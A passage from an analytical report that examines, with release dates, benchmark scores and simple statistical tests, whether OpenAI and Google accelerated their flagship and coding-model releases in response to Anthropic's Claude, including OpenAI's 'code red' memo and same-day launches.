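If a model counts only when it beats the last counted leader by at least 3 points, just eight models since GPT-4 qualify. From June 2024, the gaps between them are 84, 96, 120, 174, 65, 84 and 49 days, with a median of 84. The 174-day gap is due to GPT-5 missing the threshold by 0.06 points. The latest gap is the shortest, but the series as a whole has nothing like the yearly halving in Segreto's count. Tunguz made a similar calculation on the Artificial Analysis index and found a median of about three and a half months between large steps.

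The best score rose at a nearly constant rate while releases multiplied. Epoch AI's straight-line fit to the leading models' scores from September 2024 to June 2026 rises 14 points a year. Divided by the number of flagships Segreto counts, that is about 0.5 points per release in 2025 and 0.3 in 2026. Much of the faster release schedule therefore consisted of smaller improvements. The autumn of 2026 may be different, since Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's scores, puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November, about six points above the line.

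Other indexes can give quite different results. Keenable took its list of record-setting models from a separate website and averaged the last five gaps between them. The average was 147 days at the end of 2024, 16 at the end of 2025 and 28 in July 2026. The same calculation on Epoch AI's leading models gives 58, 48 and 41 days.

#### Records by company and by subject

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, measured how often a company beats its own best score, whether or not it leads the industry. Take a company *p* and a benchmark *b*, and let *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ be the dates on which the company set a new personal record. The measure is the mean time between them:

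*K*(*p*, *b*) = mean of (*t*ᵢ₊₁ − *t*ᵢ) = (*t*ₙ − *t*₁) / (*n* − 1)

A company with records in January, March and July has gaps of two and four months, so *K* is 3. Weaker models released in between don't affect *K*. The intermediate dates cancel, which gives the second form of the equation. *K* therefore depends only on the dates of the first and last records and the number of records, so it can't be used to tell whether the gaps were getting shorter.

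They applied this to eight companies and 20 benchmarks from 2023 to 2026. For coding, the median of the company medians was 3.07 months between records. The other subjects ranged from 2.47 months for reasoning to 3.28 for general indexes such as the ECI, so coding records were not unusually frequent. But only four companies had enough coding results to include.

| Company | Benchmarks | Records | Mean *K*, months | Median *K*, months |
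| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 17 | 127 | 4.39 | 2.57 |
| Anthropic | 17 | 117 | 3.08 | 2.88 |
| xAI | 8 | 23 | 2.94 | 3.03 |
| Google | 17 | 74 | 3.86 | 3.58 |
| Meta | 9 | 47 | 5.21 | 4.75 |

OpenAI is the fastest of the five by the median and the second slowest by the mean, because its records on a few benchmarks were very far apart. Anthropic is near the top by both measures. Dave and colleagues wanted a realistic reporting delay for a computer simulation of the AI market, and three months was good enough for that. The table is too coarse to rank companies that are a few weeks apart.

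Record scores on coding benchmarks have two further problems. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults, was for a long time the standard comparison. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), most of the release-day scores on it belong to Anthropic, because Anthropic publishes one with each model and the other companies largely do not. A chart of those scores would make Anthropic look busier than its rivals for that reason alone. Scores are also now close to the maximum. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, puts the leading system at 97% by September 2026, and OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark in February because test material had leaked into training data. New records on the benchmark would now become rarer even if coding models improved faster than ever.

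Personal records can also be counted across the industry. In this count, a release by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or xAI qualifies only if it scored higher on the ECI than everything the same company had released before, and models launched together count once. By the dates in Epoch AI's table, there were 14 such releases in 2024, 18 in 2025, and 15 in 2026 up to 13 August, or one every 26, 20 and 15 days respectively. The pace still rises, but by a factor of 1.7, compared with 3.6 in Segreto's count. OpenAI made five of these releases in 2024, five in 2025 and three in 2026.

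### Testing for a change in rate

With numbers this small, some apparent accelerations will be due to chance. A simple test can check for this, and Segreto's totals of 12 releases in 2024 and 24 in 2025 are a good example.

Suppose the underlying rate never changed. Each of the 36 releases was then equally likely to fall in either year, as if somebody had tossed a coin for it. The chance of getting 24 or more in the second year is the chance of at least 24 heads in 36 tosses:

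*P* = [C(36, 24) + C(36, 25) + … + C(36, 36)] / 2³⁶ ≈ 0.033

Here C(36, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* releases out of 36. A constant rate would produce a jump this large about 3% of the time, so the pace probably did rise. If the periods have different lengths, a release falls in the second period with probability *T*₂ / (*T*₁ + *T*₂) instead of 1/2, where *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the lengths in days.

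Single companies rarely have enough releases to show a statistically significant increase. SwiftAlerts found that Anthropic's yearly rate roughly tripled to six, so it started at about two. If the rate were constant, a result at least as lopsided as two releases followed by six would still occur 14% of the time. For a company that goes from four releases to eight, the figure is 19%. A doubling falls below the customary 5% threshold only at about ten releases followed by twenty, and few companies release that many flagships in a year.

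The test assumes that releases are independent of each other, which is not quite true. A company needs time to prepare its next model, so its releases are more evenly spaced than random events would be, and the test detects changes less readily than it should. Pooling releases across companies has the opposite effect, because companies launch in the same week as their rivals. A burst of five launches may be closer to one event than to five, so the test finds changes too readily. The test also fails if someone searches the release record for the date with the biggest contrast and then tests that date. The dates to test therefore have to come from Claude's history, not from the rivals' release records.

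### Before and after Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024, which is about the earliest plausible start of Claude's lead in coding. If that lead set off the acceleration, the pooled gap between releases should have been steady until then and shorter afterwards.

The table divides the releases at that date, leaving out Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself. The Epoch AI columns use the personal-record rule for the five US companies. Björkegren's list covers eight companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, and counts Google's small open-weight Gemma models.

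| Period | Days | Epoch AI: releases | Days per release | Björkegren: releases | Days per release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 March to 31 December 2023 | 292 | 5 | 58 | 8 | 37 |
| 1 January to 19 June 2024 | 171 | 5 | 34 | 10 | 17 |
| 21 June to 31 December 2024 | 194 | 8 | 24 | 10 | 19 |

In both lists the gap had already shrunk before Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, by about 40% in one and by half in the other. Some of this drop comes from the pooling effect, especially in Björkegren's list, where several companies were new. After June, the gap kept falling in Epoch AI's data but rose slightly in Björkegren's.

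Some of Epoch AI's dates are for later versions of a model. For example, it dates Gemini 1.5 Pro to May, but outsiders could first use the model in February. Correcting these dates doesn't move any model from one side of the 20 June cutoff to the other.

None of the changes is large enough to rule out chance. In Epoch AI's data, a constant release rate would have a 29% chance of producing the increase before June and a 37% chance of producing the one after it. In Björkegren's list, the chance for the earlier increase is 8%, which is the strongest result here. Removing Anthropic's own releases, which can't be a reaction to Claude, leaves four releases before the split in Epoch AI's data (one every 43 days) and seven after it (one every 28 days). A constant rate would have a 35% chance of producing that difference.

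These dates give no good reason to think that Claude 3.5 Sonnet started the acceleration, and some reason to think it was already under way. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also supports an earlier start, since it dates the faster growth of the best ECI score to April 2024. The dates don't rule out an effect from Claude later that year, because with eight releases in six months, even a substantial effect would be hard to tell from chance.

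## OpenAI

Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI released a new flagship every 113 days on average. From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the average was 58 days. Most of the speed-up happened in a single winter. The gaps then grew again while OpenAI's executives were telling staff that they had to catch up with Anthropic.

### The release record

The dates below come mainly from endoflife.date, a site that tracks software releases and end-of-support dates, and from OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers. The two sometimes differ by days or weeks because OpenAI often puts a model into ChatGPT or Codex before offering it through its API. The table uses the earlier date. Epoch AI dates GPT-5.1 to its API release, a day later, so its gaps before and after that model are 98 and 28 days instead of 97 and 29.

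| Flagship | Date | Days since previous | ECI | Days since Anthropic's last main release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | – | 129.1 (August version) | – |
| o1-preview (preview) | 12 September 2024 | 122 | 135.9 | 84 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 84 | 142.7 | 44 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 132 | 147.1 | 51 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 | 150.0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 | 149.8 | 44 |
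| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 | 153.8 | 17 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | 155.9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 | 156.2 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | 158.6 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (limited preview) | 26 June 2026 | 64 | – | 17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 69 | – | 2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 | – | at least 8 |

The last column adds Claude Fable 5.1 to the Anthropic releases listed earlier. *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, and a new price war* (Willison, 2026) links to Willison's test of Fable 5.1, and the table uses that test's publication date, 1 September 2026.

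GPT-4.5 is excluded because it was only ever a research preview. OpenAI released it on 27 February 2025 and announced its retirement 46 days later. Including it would split the 132-day gap before o3 into 84 and 48 days. GPT-5.6 has two possible release dates. OpenAI gave a limited group access on 26 June and everyone else access on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that OpenAI staggered the rollout at the US government's request. Using the 9 July date, the gaps around GPT-5.6 are 77 and 56 days.

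OpenAI's releases sped up after only one of the three dates worth checking in Claude's history, November 2025. The gaps between its flagship models had been around 100 days, and the three after GPT-5.1 were 29, 56 and 28 days. But Gemini 3 Pro also came out that November, so the dates alone can't show whether OpenAI was responding to Google, Anthropic or neither. After Claude Code came out in February 2025, OpenAI's next flagship arrived at the end of a 132-day gap, the longest in the table, and the one after that took 113 days. After Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the gaps were longer than they had been in the spring.

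The change could also be due to chance. OpenAI released five more flagships in the 560 days between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5, and seven in the following year. If its underlying rate had been constant, the second period would have had at least this many releases about 15% of the time. The evidence for a change is somewhat stronger than that, because this test tends to miss changes in a single company's pace.

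OpenAI released models more than twice as often after GPT-5, but they improved at nearly the same rate. Its flagship score on the ECI rose 7.3 points in the 245 days from o1 to GPT-5, over two releases, and 8.6 points in the 259 days from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, over five releases. The rate of progress rose by only about a tenth, which is well within the uncertainty of the scores. This suggests that OpenAI mostly spread similar progress over more releases. GPT-5.2 was a clear improvement, but GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower than GPT-5, and GPT-5.4 gained less than half a point on its predecessor.

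### Coding models and the rest

OpenAI had no coding-focused model in 2024. Then it released seven in under ten months.

| Coding model | Date | Days since previous | Days after its general counterpart | Days until available in the API |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | – | – | 0 |
| codex-1 (preview) | 16 May 2025 | 32 | 30 (o3) | – |
| GPT-5-Codex | 15 September 2025 | 122 | 39 | 8 |
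| GPT-5.1-Codex | 13 November 2025 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 6 | 7 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 December 2025 | 29 | 7 | 27 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 49 | 26 days before | 19 |

GPT-4.1 is the borderline case for a coding model. OpenAI advertised better coding, better instruction-following and longer inputs, but Epoch AI describes the model as optimized for code. The Codex agent ran on codex-1, a version of o3. Most of the others were also general models with extra training for long programming tasks, so they took much less work than a new flagship model.

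This record supports the prediction that coding releases should speed up more than others. In the eleven months after GPT-4o, OpenAI released two more flagships (three counting GPT-4.5) and no coding-focused models. In the ten months from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.3-Codex, it released four general flagships and seven coding models. The wait for a Codex version also shrank, from 39 days after GPT-5 to about a week or less with 5.1 and 5.2. With 5.3, the coding model came first, and the version for ordinary ChatGPT users followed 26 days later.

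The timing of OpenAI's coding releases fits a response to Claude Code better than one to Opus 4.5. GPT-4.1 came out 49 days after Claude Code, and OpenAI's command-line coding agent followed two days later. Three of the four Codex models that OpenAI released between September and December 2025 came out before Opus 4.5. But Claude Code may not have prompted the whole effort, because OpenAI was already moving in this direction. It had released o3-mini, a small reasoning model that it said was optimized for science, mathematics and coding, 24 days before Claude Code appeared.

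After February 2026, OpenAI's coding and general releases can no longer be compared as separate groups, because the company folded its coding line into its main models. GPT-5.3-Codex was already both a coding model and a general one, and OpenAI presented it as a tool for slide decks and spreadsheets as well as software. By September, according to 9to5Mac, the company was calling its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, the best model for software engineering to date. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as a model for "complex coding and professional work." If the GPT-6 models count as coding models, OpenAI's coding releases continued after February, but they are largely the same models as its general releases.

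Image and voice models offer a better comparison for 2026, since they have little to do with programming. OpenAI's changelog shows gaps of 237, 126, 140 and 57 days between the API releases of its main image models from April 2025 to November 2026. The gaps for its real-time voice models, starting with the finished version of August 2025, were 179, 73 and 60 days. Releases in both lines sped up by a factor of three or four. Losing programmers to Claude doesn't explain this speedup, which suggests that OpenAI had become faster at releasing models in general. However, the samples are tiny, and OpenAI shut down its video app in the same period.

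### What OpenAI was reacting to

DeepSeek provided the first clear provocation on 20 January 2025, when it released R1, a reasoning model that came close to o1 and that anyone could download. A week later Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. This was a direct admission that OpenAI was responding to a competitor, though the competitor was DeepSeek rather than Anthropic.

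R1 had little visible effect on OpenAI's release dates. OpenAI released o3-mini four days after Altman's post, but he had said before R1 appeared that o3-mini was due in about two weeks. OpenAI's research agent followed on 2 February and GPT-4.5 on 27 February. OpenAI had announced its next flagship, o3, before R1 came out, but didn't release it until April. R1 may have moved some smaller launches by days or weeks, but it didn't shorten the time between flagships.

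#### The code red

Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff on 1 December 2025, thirteen days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro and a week after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Goldman (2025) links the alarm to Google's comeback with Gemini 3 and to increasingly fierce competition with other rivals, including Anthropic and Meta. The memo's content suggests that Altman was concerned about the consumer chatbot. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares 'code red'* (2025) quotes him as writing, "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," and reports that he wanted the service to be faster, more reliable and easier to personalize.

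Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman asked staff to delay other work, including autonomous AI agents. Claude was ahead in coding agents, so a company worried mainly about Claude would probably not have postponed work on agents. This makes it difficult to read the code red as a response to Anthropic's success with programmers, although the memo may not have covered Codex, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex two and a half weeks later.

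GPT-5.2 came out ten days after the memo and scored 0.3 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro on the ECI. OpenAI can't have developed it in ten days. SiliconANGLE reports that a new flagship reasoning model was already in development, and TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Slack memo* (2025) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, claimed internal models already matched or beat Gemini 3. Chen had good reason to reassure people, but GPT-5.2's score supports his claim. The code red may have brought the launch forward by some weeks. The 29-day gap before GPT-5.2 is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI had learned to build models faster.

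A week after the memo, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says 'code red' will force the company to focus* (Nolan, 2025) described OpenAI as working harder to win business customers. This effort soon brought it into direct competition with Anthropic.

#### The turn towards coding

By March 2026, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, had told a staff meeting that Anthropic's recent gains should be a "wake-up call", according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said. She said OpenAI was behaving "as if it's a code red" and that Altman and Chen were choosing lower-priority work to cut so that the company could concentrate on coding tools and business customers.

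Press accounts attribute OpenAI's shift to coding tools to competition from Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools* calls it a direct response to Anthropic's growing dominance among businesses. DT Next's *High-wire act*, which carries New York Times reporting, says Altman, Simo and the finance chief, Sarah Friar, had spent recent months reviewing OpenAI's projects and decided to put resources into Codex. In internal messages, Simo stressed catching up in areas that competitors such as Anthropic dominated.

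OpenAI gave up other products to focus on coding. In late March, Altman told staff that the company would wind down the Sora video app. *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps 'Spud' AI Model* reports that employees had complained about how much computing power the app used while OpenAI was competing with Anthropic and Google. By August, the company had also begun to wind down its Atlas browser and had merged the Codex and ChatGPT teams, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*. This is the strongest evidence in OpenAI's record that Claude changed what a rival did, because moving people and computing power from video to coding affects which models the company can build and is a bigger sacrifice than changing a launch date.

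OpenAI's urgency comes from trailing Anthropic in coding revenue. AgentLab's *Inside OpenAI's Race to Catch Up to Claude Code*, a summary of a March 2026 WIRED article, puts Claude Code's annualized revenue at $2.5 billion and Codex's at $1 billion. The summary traces the gap to choices OpenAI made years earlier. OpenAI paused its original Codex work after ChatGPT took off in late 2022, while Anthropic concentrated on coding and trained its models on messy, real code. OpenAI also tried to buy the coding company Windsurf for $3 billion, but the deal collapsed over complications with Microsoft.

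Altman told TIME in August 2026 that OpenAI had made mistakes in product direction and in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. "We fell behind where we wanted to be," he said, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down*. eWeek includes the remark in an account of how Anthropic overtook OpenAI, though the remark doesn't name Anthropic. By then, Anthropic's annualized revenue was over $65 billion and OpenAI's was about $40 billion.

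Simo's remarks bear out the prediction that a rival's executives would name Anthropic, but their timing fits the charge poorly. OpenAI's three shortest gaps between flagships ended with GPT-5.2 in December, GPT-5.4 in early March and GPT-5.5 in April. Simo spoke in mid-March, after two of those launches and shortly before the third. After that, each flagship took OpenAI longer than the one before.

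The argument could still hold for two reasons. OpenAI may have felt the pressure well before anyone described it publicly, as the reporting on its long project review suggests. Outside constraints may also have hidden a speed-up later in 2026. The government delayed the full release of GPT-5.6, and by August Altman was saying that OpenAI was slowing down for the sake of safety. Techzine wrote in July that OpenAI reportedly expected GPT-6 sooner than planned, possibly as its real response to Fable 5. If that is right, pressure from Anthropic did bring forward a whole generation of OpenAI's models. But the report is too tentative to be strong evidence, and the 69-day gap before GPT-6 Astra was not unusually short.

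OpenAI did change which models it released. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days apart, and between them OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna together, then GPT-6.1 Sol, then GPT-6.1 Terra. Counting these cheaper models reduces the average gap between releases that autumn to 19 days, which makes OpenAI's pace look faster than ever.

### Launches on the same day

OpenAI and Anthropic have released models on the same day at least three times since August 2025. The three cases differ quite a lot.

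On 5 August 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4.1 and OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. The larger gpt-oss model scored 140.6 on the ECI, nearly four points below Opus 4.1. Opus 4.1 and gpt-oss also had different buyers. OpenAI released its flagship, GPT-5, two days later.

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released their best coding models, in what the press described as a duel. According to OODA Loop, OpenAI timed its announcement of GPT-5.3-Codex to coincide with Anthropic's release of Opus 4.6. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that both launches were set for the same date and time and that Anthropic then moved its own 15 minutes earlier. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI could have matched Anthropic's original time before Anthropic changed it. If ForkLog is right, Anthropic is the only company known to have changed its launch time that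 day.

Anthropic and OpenAI had little time to adjust their messages. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) points out that Anthropic was still comparing Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.2 when GPT-5.3-Codex appeared. OpenAI also wasn't ready to offer the model to everyone, so users of its Codex tools got it at once but developers waited 19 days for the API.

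On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna about an hour later, by Willison's account. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters*, presents the second launch as an answer to the first. OpenAI could have published a prepared announcement within that hour, but it must have finished the models earlier. The prices look more like a response, because Anthropic had just cut the price of Opus by 20%, to the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI priced GPT-6 Sol at half of that. However, Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs*, quotes OpenAI as attributing the price cut to cheaper ways of running its models, which it would have needed to work out in advance.

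Three days after that launch, OpenAI fixed a fault that had made both models worse at understanding images, and four days later it released GPT-6.1 Sol. This could be a sign of haste, although OpenAI had also fixed a small image fault in GPT-5.4 eight days after releasing it in March, when Anthropic had launched nothing for more than two weeks.

#### How likely are the coincidences?

A rough calculation helps to show whether the shared dates need an explanation. If one company launches on *a* days and another on *b* days out of *N* working days, and neither pays attention to the other, the expected number of shared days is

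λ = *a* × *b* / *N*

and the chance of two or more is roughly

*P* = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ)

From January to November 2026, OpenAI released six flagship models and Anthropic made eight main releases, taking 1 September as the date of Fable 5.1 and 9 November as the date of Fable 5.2. The two companies' flagship dates matched only once, on 5 February. If the releases had fallen at random across the period's roughly 230 working days, the expected number of matches would be 48/230, or 0.21. The chance of at least one match would be about 19%, so a single match is not remarkable.

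There are two matches only if GPT-6 Sol is counted. Franzen describes Sol as a mid-priced model below the flagship, and the only reason to include it is that its date matched. Adding Sol alone gives OpenAI seven releases and raises λ to 0.24. The chance of two or more matches is then about 2.5%, low enough to look like evidence of deliberate timing. Adding all the cheaper models, as consistency requires, gives OpenAI eleven release days and Anthropic at least ten, and raises that chance to about 8%.

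Launches also cluster on certain weekdays. Four of OpenAI's six flagships came out on a Thursday, and six of Anthropic's eight on a Tuesday or Thursday. Companies that favor the same weekdays will launch on the same date more often by chance. Given these weekday patterns, the chance of at least one match between flagships is about 29%. With Sol included, the chance of two matches is about 6%.

All of these figures make the suspicion look better supported than it is, because people thought of the test after they had noticed the coincidences. A shared date with another rival would have attracted attention too. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* notes, for example, that GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July 2026, the same day as Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. A fair test would fix the companies, the models and the period in advance and then wait for new launches.

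#### Launches soon after Anthropic's

Releases that came shortly after a rival's are more suggestive of a race. GPT-5 came two days after Opus 4.1. GPT-5.5 came one week after Anthropic's latest model at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). GPT-6 Astra came about two days after Fable 5.1, and GPT-6.2 Astra at least eight days after Fable 5.2.

If the two companies' schedules were unrelated, an OpenAI launch would be equally likely to fall at any point between one Anthropic launch and the next, and the average would be halfway. Leaving out the tie on 5 February, the seven OpenAI flagships from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra launched, on average, 30% of the way through that interval. An average that low would occur by chance about 3% of the time, or 7% if GPT-5.6 is dated to 9 July. This test was also devised after the launches, but it uses every flagship whose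 position is known, which left less room for selective choices.

The pattern fits the prediction that a rival's launches should come soon after Anthropic's, but it would look the same if Anthropic were the one reacting. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 two days before GPT-5, which people had been expecting all summer, and according to ForkLog, it deliberately went first on 5 February. A company that hears of a rival's coming launch has a good reason to announce its own news before the rival gets everyone's attention. The dates are therefore decent evidence that the two companies watch each other, but almost no evidence about which of them sets the pace.

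#### Earlier coincidences

Releases from OpenAI and Anthropic began to coincide before Claude led in coding. GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on the same day in March 2023, when few programmers had heard of Claude.

In 2024, several OpenAI announcements came on the same day as a major Google announcement or event, or the day before. OpenAI announced Sora on 15 February, the same day that Google announced Gemini 1.5. It made GPT-4 Turbo with Vision generally available on 9 April, the day Google's annual cloud conference opened, and presented GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's main developer conference. Google publishes its conference dates months ahead, so OpenAI could have matched them without inside information. These three cases were picked from a busy year and some may be coincidences, but the 13 May date is hard to attribute to chance.

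OpenAI therefore competed for attention with whichever company seemed most threatening at the time, usually Google in 2024 and often Anthropic by 2026. If Claude had been weaker, OpenAI would probably have competed with another company in the same way.

### Moving a launch and building a model faster

A rival's launch can speed up a model's release only when the model is nearly finished. Palazzolo and Efrati reported in late March 2026 that Altman had told staff OpenAI had completed the initial development of GPT-5.5, and the model came out about a month later. A rival's launch during that month could have changed the release date by days, perhaps by a couple of weeks, but it would have come too late to change how long the model took to build.

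Launching every model early by the same amount doesn't shorten the gaps between launches. Suppose a company would normally launch models on days 0, 100, 200 and 300, and pressure from a rival leads it to launch each one a week early. The launches move to days −7, 93, 193 and 293, and the gaps are still 100 days. To shorten every gap, the company would have to bring each launch forward by more than the one before. OpenAI's average gap fell by 55 days after GPT-5, and there have been eight gaps since, so if rushed launches alone explained the drop, GPT-6.2 Astra would have come out about 440 days early.

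OpenAI can also claim an earlier launch date by giving some users access to a model before others. It released four of its Codex models in its own products 8 to 27 days before offering them through the API. It did the same with GPT-5.5, explaining that it still had to finish additional cybersecurity protections, but API access followed the next day.

Releasing a model even a few days earlier can matter for safety if those days are taken from testing, and a company that gives up a week of checks to beat a rival is racing. But lasting acceleration requires more computing power, better methods, more people, or smaller steps between models. OpenAI clearly took smaller steps, and it has said that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex helped to build the finished model. In 2026 it also moved people and computing power to coding, which is the most plausible way for Anthropic to have had a lasting effect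 on its pace. The results should appear mainly in the GPT-6 generation, because models take a long time to build and Techzine reports that GPT-5.6 was the last to use the older pretraining. So far, the GPT-6 flagships have come out at longer intervals than any of OpenAI's flagships from the previous winter.

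## Google

Google's flagship releases barely sped up while Claude led in coding. Its two longest recent waits for a new flagship, 238 days in 2025 and 223 in 2026, came when many programmers preferred Claude. Google responded to Anthropic mostly with people, money and internal tools.

### The release record

Most of the dates below come from Google's developer changelog (2026), which labels each model as experimental, preview or generally available. "Generally available" means that Google considers the model finished. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026) copies the later entries.

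| Flagship | First outside access | Days since previous | General availability | Days since previous | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15 February 2024 | – | 23 May 2024 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 5 February 2025 | 356 | Preview only | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 48 | 17 June 2025 | 390 | 146.2 (June version) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 238 | Preview only | – | 153.4 |
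| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 93 | Preview only | – | 155.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 (limited) | 223 | 13 October 2026 | 483 | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | 41 | 10 November 2026 | 28 | – |

Like GPT-5.6, Argon has two dates because it was released in stages. On 30 September, Google gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Everyone else got access two weeks later (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

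Whether to count previews as releases matters more for Google than for any other company so far. Counting from first access, Google released a flagship every 167 days on average. Counting only general availability, the average is 300 days, and Google released no flagship for the 16 months between June 2025 and October 2026. The second count is misleading because customers used Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro as ordinary products. Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, 111 days after releasing it, while it was still a preview.

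Counting updates as releases makes Google's pace look faster. Google replaced the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 6 May and updated the model again on 5 June. If each version counts as a release, the 238-day gap between the March version and Gemini 3 Pro becomes gaps of 42, 30 and 166 days. Epoch AI dates the final version of 2.5 Pro to 17 June, which shortens the last gap to 154 days.

The first prediction does poorly on any of these counts. After Claude Code appeared in February 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro within a month, too soon to be much of a response, and then took 238 days to release its next flagship. After Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, Google's next two gaps were 93 and 223 days. A noticeably short gap, the 41 days between Argon and Carbon, appears only after Fable 5 came out in June 2026. Google released three flagships in the 648 days between Gemini 1.5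 Pro and Opus 4.5, and three more in the following year. If the release rate were constant, there would be at least three releases in the second period about 39% of the time.

Google kept improving its models during a long gap between releases. Gemini 3 Pro scored 7.3 points higher on the ECI than the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google delivered that gain in one release, while OpenAI took two releases to make the same gain between o1 and GPT-5.

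### The Flash models

Google released its cheaper Flash models more often after May 2026. From Gemini 1.5 Flash in May 2024 to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, the gaps between new versions were 215, 127, 244 and 153 days. The next three versions followed at intervals of 63, 23 and 20 days. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google offers as the replacement for 3.8 Flash, came 71 days later.

Google also began to present its Flash models as coding-focused releases. In April 2025, it described 2.5 Flash as optimized for price and performance. It later described 3.5 Flash as a model for coding and agentic tasks (long jobs that a model carries out by itself), and 3.8 Flash as built for long software engineering projects.

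This is the best support in Google's record for the second prediction, and the timing fits because the short gaps began after Fable 5. At a constant release rate, the chance of at least four new Flash models between then and early December, counting Hydrogen, would be about 5%. Without Hydrogen, the chance of at least three would be 13%. Google's other products didn't accelerate as sharply. Gaps between its main Gemini image models grew from 86 to 98 to 124 days between August 2025 and June 2026. Its video models came out faster, with the last two gaps at 58 and 70 days, compared with about 90 in 2025.

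However, these were small steps. Google's description of 3.6 Flash focuses on a lower price and fixes for developers' complaints that its predecessor wrote too much. Google had also chosen the pace in advance. On an earnings call in July 2026, Pichai said that Google was aiming to release models "almost at a monthly cadence", according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). The Decoder noted that the delayed flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, didn't seem to be part of that plan.

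The changelog also casts doubt on SwiftAlerts' claim that Google was releasing models rapidly in the second quarter of 2026. Google released only one new main Gemini model in that quarter, 3.5 Flash. The burst of releases came between July and September, after SwiftAlerts had published.

The Flash models also make it harder to say which releases count as flagships. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 154.9 on the ECI, only 0.2 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a later Flash model may well have been Google's most capable by the summer. Counting 3.5 Flash as a flagship would split the 223-day gap into 89 and 134 days, which would make Google look much less inactive, though still slower than OpenAI.

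### Google's own calendar

A competing explanation is that Google times its model releases to its own events, above all I/O, its developer conference each May. This explanation fits the smaller models well. Google released Gemini 1.5 Flash four days before the 2024 conference opened. On the first day of the 2025 conference, it released seven models, including an update to 2.5 Flash and several for speech and music. It opened the 2026 conference with 3.5 Flash and a new coding agent for developers.

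None of the seven flagships in the table first reached users within a month of I/O. The closest to an exception is the May 2025 update to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released two weeks before the conference. Android Central's *Google upgrades Gemini 2.5 Pro preview model, with a stable release coming* reports that Google called this update the "I/O Edition".

Google's flagships instead follow a yearly pattern. The first four Gemini generations launched in December 2023, December 2024 (with an experimental 2.0 Flash), November 2025 and September 2026, at intervals of 371, 342 and 316 days. In each of the first three generations, a stronger model followed in February or March. Long waits from spring to autumn are normal for Google and have shortened only gradually, from 300 days in 2024 to 238 in 2025 and 223 in 2026. The two gaps in which Google seems to have stood still while Claude pulled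 ahead are mostly due to this pattern.

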